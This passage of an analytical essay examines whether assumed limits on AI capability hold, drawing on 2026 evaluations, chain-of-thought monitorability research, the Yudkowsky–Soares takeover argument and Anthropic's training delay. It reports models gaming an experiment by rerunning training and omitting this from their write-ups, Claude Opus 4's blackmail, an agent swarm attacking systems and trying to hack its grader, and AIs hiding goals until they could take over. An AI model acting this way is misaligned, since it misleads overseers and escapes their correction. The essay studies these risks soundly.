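Many people, including some leaders of AI companies, think AI that improves itself without human help could be extremely dangerous, so a developer will probably want to say that its models can't yet do AI research on their own. This limit has held up better than the ones on biology and hacking.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after the researchers accounted for its slower speed and excluded improvements due to luck. Two newer models also failed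 to match the human method, though they had probably learned about it in training.

The limit also held in other tests from 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates no model in that family at the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, and Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research problems. But Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, think a model from a year earlier would have done far worse, and give no reason to expect the limit to hold for long.

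Their experiment also shows how people could wrongly conclude that an assumption about AI's limits no longer holds. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Anyone who relied on those write-ups would have thought AI had begun to make discoveries in AI research.

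The researchers could see what had happened partly because the models reason in writing before they answer. In that writing, Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Many developers hope to use such text to catch misbehavior. This approach assumes that a model can't carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing it down where people can read it.

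In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups called monitoring a model's written reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" in their paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They think it works because current models need the written text as working memory for hard tasks. They also describe several ways it could stop working. If training rewards only correct final answers, the text might drift from readable language. If developers penalize models for writing down bad intentions, the models may learn to leave them out. Future models might also do most of their reasoning without words. This is a good way to state an assumption about AI's limits, because other people can see which changes would end it, though not when they would happen.

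*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2025) found that most leading models could be monitored fairly easily, though not perfectly, through their written reasoning, and that reward-based training at the scale then in use hadn't made this much worse. The transcripts from Epoch AI's experiment suggest that the written reasoning was still informative in late 2026. As part of Anthropic's risk assessment, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview now examines abilities including "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping". The assumption that models' reasoning can be monitored has so far lasted more than a year, even though its own supporters called it fragile. This is evidence against the idea that limits always lapse early.

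### Deploying, observing and patching

Even if limits lapse often, that may not matter much as long as people can repair the damage. Barnett and colleagues argue that engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appeared, and that the same method has worked for AI. Language models became far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Barnett and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI releasing its models, watching for problems and correcting them, without any general solution to alignment.

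This is a serious argument against spending a lot to remove assumptions about AI's limits. Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions on biology fit it fairly well. Both companies noticed that an old assumption was weakening and added protections, and none of their documents reports that a catastrophe came first.

But observing problems and patching them also assumes a limit on AI, which is that problems will appear while they are still small enough to fix, and that people can fix them faster than they do harm. The Mythos Preview case gives some reason to doubt this. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the possible flaws the model had found. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone and waited for problems, attackers could have used it to find the same flaws before anyone fixed them. Anthropic gave defenders a head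 start because it didn't trust ordinary patching to be quick enough. The companies didn't rely only on observing and patching in their other decisions either, since they added the biological protections before anyone had seen the harm.

The record also covers only systems whose failures people survived, as any such record must. Whether the method would work for a superintelligence depends on whether people would get more than one try. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast only one try, and Barnett and colleagues reject that forecast.

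### What these cases can show

People hear about a limit on AI when a model gets past it. The jump from two exploits to 181 made news around the world, but hardly anyone writes about a model that still can't do something. Choosing cases from the news would therefore make limits look shorter-lived than they are.

One way around this is to count every limit on a list drawn up in advance. OpenAI's safety framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. At the start of July 2025, OpenAI wasn't treating any of its models as High in any of them. Later that month it began treating ChatGPT agent as High in the biological and chemical category, but not in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, neither the agent nor earlier models could finish a simulated attack on a small retailer's network unless the testers gave them part of the code.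 By July 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity too. Two of the three limits had therefore lapsed in about a year, while the limit on AI self-improvement had held.

This count is fairer than one based on headlines, but it is tiny, and OpenAI presumably chose those three areas because it expected trouble in them. The count also partly measures caution, because a company that is quick to say "we can't rule this out" will record more lapses than a careless company with identical models.

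A limit can lapse without causing harm. Opus 4 may never have been able to give anyone significant help with a weapon, and if it could, the classifiers may have stopped it. To find out how dangerous it is to rely on limits, researchers would also have to know how often a lapse leads to damage. For the choice between designs A and B, the record is evidence of how often capability exceeds what people planned for, which is only one of the things that determine the probability p.

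The most important gap in this record is that it doesn't cover extreme capability. All the limits above were close to what models could already do, and they lapsed or held within a couple of years. They give little evidence of whether a barrier would hold against a system far beyond any that exists. Even a long record can mislead. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, through all the audits that made the system famous. Judged by its age, "Nobody can crash OpenBSD this way" would have looked like a very reliable limit, but only the people and tools of those 27 years had tested it. Mythos Preview was better at searching and found the flaw for less than $20,000, including the cost of the runs that didn't find it.

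There is good evidence so far that limits near the frontier of AI capability are often short-lived, and moderately good evidence that outside forecasters overestimate how long they last. The evidence is weak on whether people who write safety arguments make the same mistake, since in the clearest cases the company had given a warning.

### Writing limits down with expiry dates

To test the claim properly, developers would have to record their limit assumptions before anyone knows how long they will last. Whenever a safety argument depended on one, the developer would add it to a public list. The entry would describe a measurement and the result that would end the assumption. It would also give an expiry date and how confident the authors were that the limit would hold until then. Anthropic's remark about the gap between finding and exploiting flaws could have become an entry like this:

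> Until September 1, 2026, no model we have trained will produce more than 20 working exploits in our Firefox experiment. Confidence: 90 percent.

Mythos Preview would have ended this one in April. Unlike "unlikely to last very long", it could have turned out to be wrong.

After a few years, somebody outside the companies would count the entries, including those that reached their dates without anyone noticing. Suppose there are 20 and the authors gave each a 90 percent chance of lasting. About two should lapse early. If that confidence were justified and the entries were independent, the chance of six or more lapsing would be only about 1 percent. Six lapses would be strong evidence that the authors expect limits to last too long, while one or two would be evidence against this.

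A single strong model can end several entries at once, as the faster trend did to Todd's forecasts, so whoever counts the lapses should also report how many separate models or discoveries caused them. They should also publish how far ahead the expiry dates are set on average, since a developer could get a perfect record by setting every limit to expire within a week.

Measurement would be harder than counting, since results depend on how a model is tested. OpenAI warns that its results are a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, tools or training might bring out more. METR (2026), which tests leading models, said its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it handled the data. Each entry should therefore specify the tools, computing budget and scoring method in advance. Otherwise the authors could make a limit appear to hold by testing less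 thoroughly, or critics could make it appear broken by scoring more generously.

Companies already publish capability thresholds, and safety cases already list assumptions, so the main thing missing is the dates. Researchers have also begun to record predictions in advance. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the team behind CRUX, a Princeton project that tests whether AI can do research, wrote down their own predictions before running the models.

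If limits given a 90 percent chance of lasting a year did last that long nine times out of ten, designers could bound capability over that period. That would count against the design rule in the range tested, and a defender of the rule would need another reason to make designers remove those assumptions. If fewer limits lasted, designers could estimate roughly how much margin to add. Neither result would settle what happens far above the capability levels anyone can measure. But a developer who had agreed to an expiry date for an assumed limit would have to make a new safety argument on that date, even if the limit still seemed to be holding.

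## When the same argument is used as both rule and forecast

A developer who says when an assumed limit will stop holding has made a forecast that others can see is wrong if it fails. Arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, also contain forecasts, but writers don't always separate them from the design rule. They can use the same sentence about a "sufficiently intelligent" AI as advice to engineers on one page and as a prediction on the next.

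### Three steps from advice to extinction

The slide from one to the other goes like this:

1. Do not rely on the system being limited.
2. Any system that relies on limits will fail.
3. Building it will kill everyone.

Step 1 is the design rule. Step 2 is a prediction, though it can sound like a blunter version of Step 1. A climber can refuse to trust an old rope without predicting that it will snap. Steps 2 and 3 follow only with additional premises.

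| Step | Premise it needs | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Systems that rely on limits will fail | A system will outgrow a limit while people still rely on it | How long such limits have lasted |
| 2. | It will then do serious harm | What goals training produces |
| 3. Building it will kill everyone | Nobody will first build a superintelligence that is safe without limits | Progress on such designs |
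| 3. | People won't be able to stop or undo the harm | How much power AI systems gain, and how fast |
| 3. | The harm will reach every person | Whether the AI's goals leave room for people |

All five premises are predictions. A Lawfare reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't settled three questions that overlap with these premises: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

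If someone gives each premise a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones above it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Being 95 percent sure of step 3 requires being about 99 percent sure of each premise. Someone who gives each premise only even odds gets 3.1 percent. That is far too low to support the forecast that "everyone dies", but it is above the 1.9 percent at which the safer design became worthwhile in the earlier example. People can therefore have good reason to follow the rule while thinking that the forecast is probably false.

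### What the title predicts

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is step 3. It predicts what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, without predicting that anybody will. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, says the only question that matters is whether that prediction is correct.

No one would be left to confirm the title's forecast if it came true. If someone builds a superintelligence and people are still alive years later, that counts against the forecast, although a defender could say that the system wasn't quite a superintelligence or hadn't acted yet. People therefore have to judge the forecast beforehand, by the evidence for its premises.

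The design-rule reply doesn't support the forecast that everyone will die. It only gives a reason not to build something that depends on guessing how fast an AI might improve.

The uncertainty behind the rule counts against the title. If we can't tell how capable future systems will be, what goals they will have or how well defenses will work, we have little basis for putting the chance of disaster either below 1.9 percent or close to 100 percent.

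A defender can answer that we can be sure of a lower limit without being able to set an upper one. People who live beside a river may know that the next flood will cover a knee-high wall without knowing how high the water will go. This is a good answer for the first premise in the table, about AI outgrowing its limits, but it doesn't help with the premise about harm, because we can know that a system will be very capable without knowing what goals it will have.

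### One try

The book also makes an engineering argument, and the rule can support parts of it. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence. Before the gap, an AI can't kill everyone or stop its developers from changing its goals. After the gap, it could do both, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

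Let g be the capability level at which an AI could defeat everyone if it tried. People can recover and learn from a failed test below g, but not from one above it. All the test results they can learn from therefore come from below g, even though the method has to work above it.

It follows, without any forecast of failure, that engineers shouldn't assume good behavior below g will continue above it, and shouldn't plan on a second chance. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* similarly argues that if people can make AI safe by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong, they will probably survive anyway, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on cases where that process fails. This is advice about where to work, but the two cases aren't as separate as the paper suggests, because trial and error could fix nearly every problem and still miss one.

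But the fact that something has to work on the first try doesn't imply that it will fail. In 2012 NASA lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars from a hovering rocket stage, a maneuver that engineers couldn't fully rehearse on Earth, and it worked. The engineers did have well-tested theories of gravity and rockets, which let them infer from their tests how the landing would go. Whether AI researchers will have anything comparable depends on how their science develops, and the book's pessimism about that is another forecast.

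A reply in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that a situation where mistakes kill everyone differs from one where they don't, but adds that the two may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The writer thinks arguments as abstract as the book's can't establish whether the risk in moving from one situation to the other is high or low.

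However, an AI may know whether it could win, unlike a machine, which doesn't know which country it is in. If the AI's goals conflict with ours, that knowledge could change its behavior at exactly the point where testing has to stop. If they don't, crossing g may make as little difference as crossing the Pacific. So the one-try argument shows that the stakes rise sharply at g, but the chance of failure there still depends on the premise about what training produces.

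*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that this problem applies to every plan, theoretical or empirical, because each one proposes a solution before the crucial feedback is available. It recommends taking much smaller steps. A developer who claims safety up to level 8 and makes a new argument before going to level 9 follows this advice.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

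Yudkowsky and Soares defend their book's title as a forecast, not as a design rule. In their introduction, which is headed "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" and appears in *Resources for Introduction* on the book's website, they argue that the outcome can be easy to predict even though the details are hard to predict. Justifying a design rule wouldn't require that argument.

The supplementary page *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example. The page's writers couldn't predict the program's moves without being as good at chess as it is, but they could easily predict that it would beat them.

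You can know the result of a game without knowing the moves that produce it. Suppose you write down your best guess at each of Stockfish's replies and play the game out on paper. Even if you win on paper, you should expect to lose the real game, because you know that Stockfish's real moves will be better than your guesses. When one of its moves surprises you, you have probably missed something about the position.

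This reasoning is sound, and it explains how an endpoint can be easier to predict than a path. But it predicts only that a smarter AI will achieve whatever goal it pursues. The rules of chess define each player's goal and make one player's win the other's loss. Nobody has settled what a future AI's goal would be or whether its success would be a loss for people. The example therefore supports the premise that people couldn't stop a superintelligence, but not the premises that it would do harm or that the harm would reach everyone.

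Even the prediction about who wins depends on the starting position. A decent club player would beat Stockfish if it started without its queen and both rooks. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies, unless they had already handed these over. A large enough advantage in intelligence might overcome that head start, but "large enough" is another threshold without a number.

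### Whether weaker systems can settle it

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between before and after. They imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation smarter than the last. The enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else easily, but the engineers would have had more than one try, because earlier generations would have shown them what was going wrong. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through intermediate stages in the same way, and point to the record of fixing problems in released models.

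In response to the suggestion that AI might improve slowly, the book's appendix compares AIs to unfriendly dragons that somebody is trying to enslave. In the analogy, how fast the dragons grow hardly matters, because once they are mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. A bigger problem is that the comparison assumes the dragons are unfriendly, which is the main point in dispute.

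A better answer is that however slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could take over if it tried. Any weaker system that wanted to take over, and understood its own position, would have a reason to wait. Until then it would behave as well as a system with no such wish, so tests on weaker systems can't show directly what happens when an AI could take over.

Slow improvement can also produce sudden changes in what a system accomplishes, as *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any step does. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the plan 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent of the time. Testers who watch only for completed plans would see almost none and then many. They could anticipate this jump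 by measuring success on individual steps, which supports Barnett and colleagues.

However, people can see a problem and still be unable to fix it. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. It had already made the trip before it imploded in 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies have already received warnings and haven't responded meaningfully.

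This shows that weaker systems can't provide the decisive test, but they can still provide evidence. A system has to be fairly sophisticated to hide its goals and wait, so if training tends to produce hostile goals, some systems should acquire them before they are able to do that. Developers would then first catch clumsy attempts to act on those goals.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs might show no unmistakably alarming behavior while they are still too weak to be dangerous, and that small escape attempts will stop being news. But they also cite Claude Opus 4's blackmail as evidence for their theory, so a long period without such behavior has to count against it, even if only a little. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50 percent chance, and thinks alarming behavior in weak systems is 60 percent likely if the theory is true and 30 percent likely if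 it is false. Seeing the behavior should raise the theory's probability to 67 percent, and not seeing it should lower it to 36 percent.

### Retreating to the modest claim

Critics sometimes suspect that people use the design rule to avoid defending the forecast. A speaker says that building superintelligence will kill everyone. When asked for evidence, the speaker defends the much more modest claim that nobody should risk everyone's lives on an AI staying weak. Once the critic agrees, the speaker goes back to saying that everyone will die. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of move after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose owner lives in a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and retreats to a tower on a mound (the motte) when attacked.

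The move is unfair because the speaker treats agreement with the modest claim as support for the bold one. Defenders can answer that it is fine to hold both. A fire inspector may tell a theater owner never to lock the exits, and also predict that the theater will burn down within a year because its wiring is bad. If an electrician finds that the wiring is fine, the inspector should drop the prediction but keep the rule, which depends on facts about fires and crowds rather than on the wiring.

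By that standard, the charge mostly doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They state the bold claim on the cover and argue for it with evolution, chess and the behavior of existing models. Barnett and colleagues think those arguments are bad, but arguing badly for a claim isn't retreating from it. The charge applies to anyone who answers Barnett and colleagues' request for evidence by saying that threshold claims are only advice to designers.

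One way to tell whether someone separates the rule from the forecast is to ask what they would conclude if only the more modest claim, the rule, had been established. Someone who does would want safer designs but wouldn't expect everyone to die. Concluding that we should stop building AI would take a separate argument. That argument wouldn't have to show that everyone will die, since many people would stop over a 10 percent chance of extinction, but it would have to defend the 10 percent figure and show that stopping would lower the risk.

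### Delaying a training run without predicting a disaster

A company can also act on the rule without forecasting harm from the system it is about to build. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted at least six more weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision.

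The reason for the delay, "we require a higher standard than we have," is a rule. Amodei didn't say that training in November would have led to a theft or a disaster, so a successful training run in January won't prove the delay pointless. Two other measures he announced are also rules. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

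Amodei's wider case for slowing down does include forecasts. He made most of it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two main reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program grading them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds reasons for not stopping altogether.

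| Reason | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The next models need a higher standard than Anthropic had in November | Rule | An argument that the standard is too strict or too lax for what it costs |
| Every leading developer should act as if the swarm incident had happened to it | Rule | Signs that the incident came from something peculiar to OpenAI |
| Self-improving AI could outrun people's ability to control it | Prediction about what could happen | Control methods that keep improving as fast as the AI |
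| In six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers | Dated prediction about what could happen | Thorough tests in September 2027 that find no such ability |
| With more time, researchers can greatly reduce the risk | Prediction | A delay that produces no better methods |
| It is possible to build AI safely | Prediction | Repeated failure to do so, if people survive it |

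So "no incident prompted it" is true of the six weeks but not of the whole policy, which is based partly on an incident at another company and partly on the pace of Anthropic's own work. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company needs this kind of evidence to decide how much to spend on following the rule.

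Amodei differs most clearly from Yudkowsky and Soares in predicting that safe AI is possible. In his earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He now writes that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts rather than argues that good practice can make the risks very small. That is a fair criticism of the newer essay's introduction. Barnett and colleagues make the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. Amodei's optimism needs evidence as much as Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism does.

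Both sides could accept the design rule and still disagree about whether to stop. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that the chance of things going well is about 80 percent if a careful company builds advanced AI quickly and about 60 percent if one of its competitors does. If the careful company stopped alone, everyone's chances would then fall by 20 percentage points. If the book's title is right, both figures are close to zero, and leaving the work to competitors makes no one less safe.

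Another commenter wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and already planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training. Outsiders can't tell from an essay. But Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January, and Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. If Anthropic wrote down in November what the higher standard required, those evaluators can check in January whether it met that standard before ending the delay.
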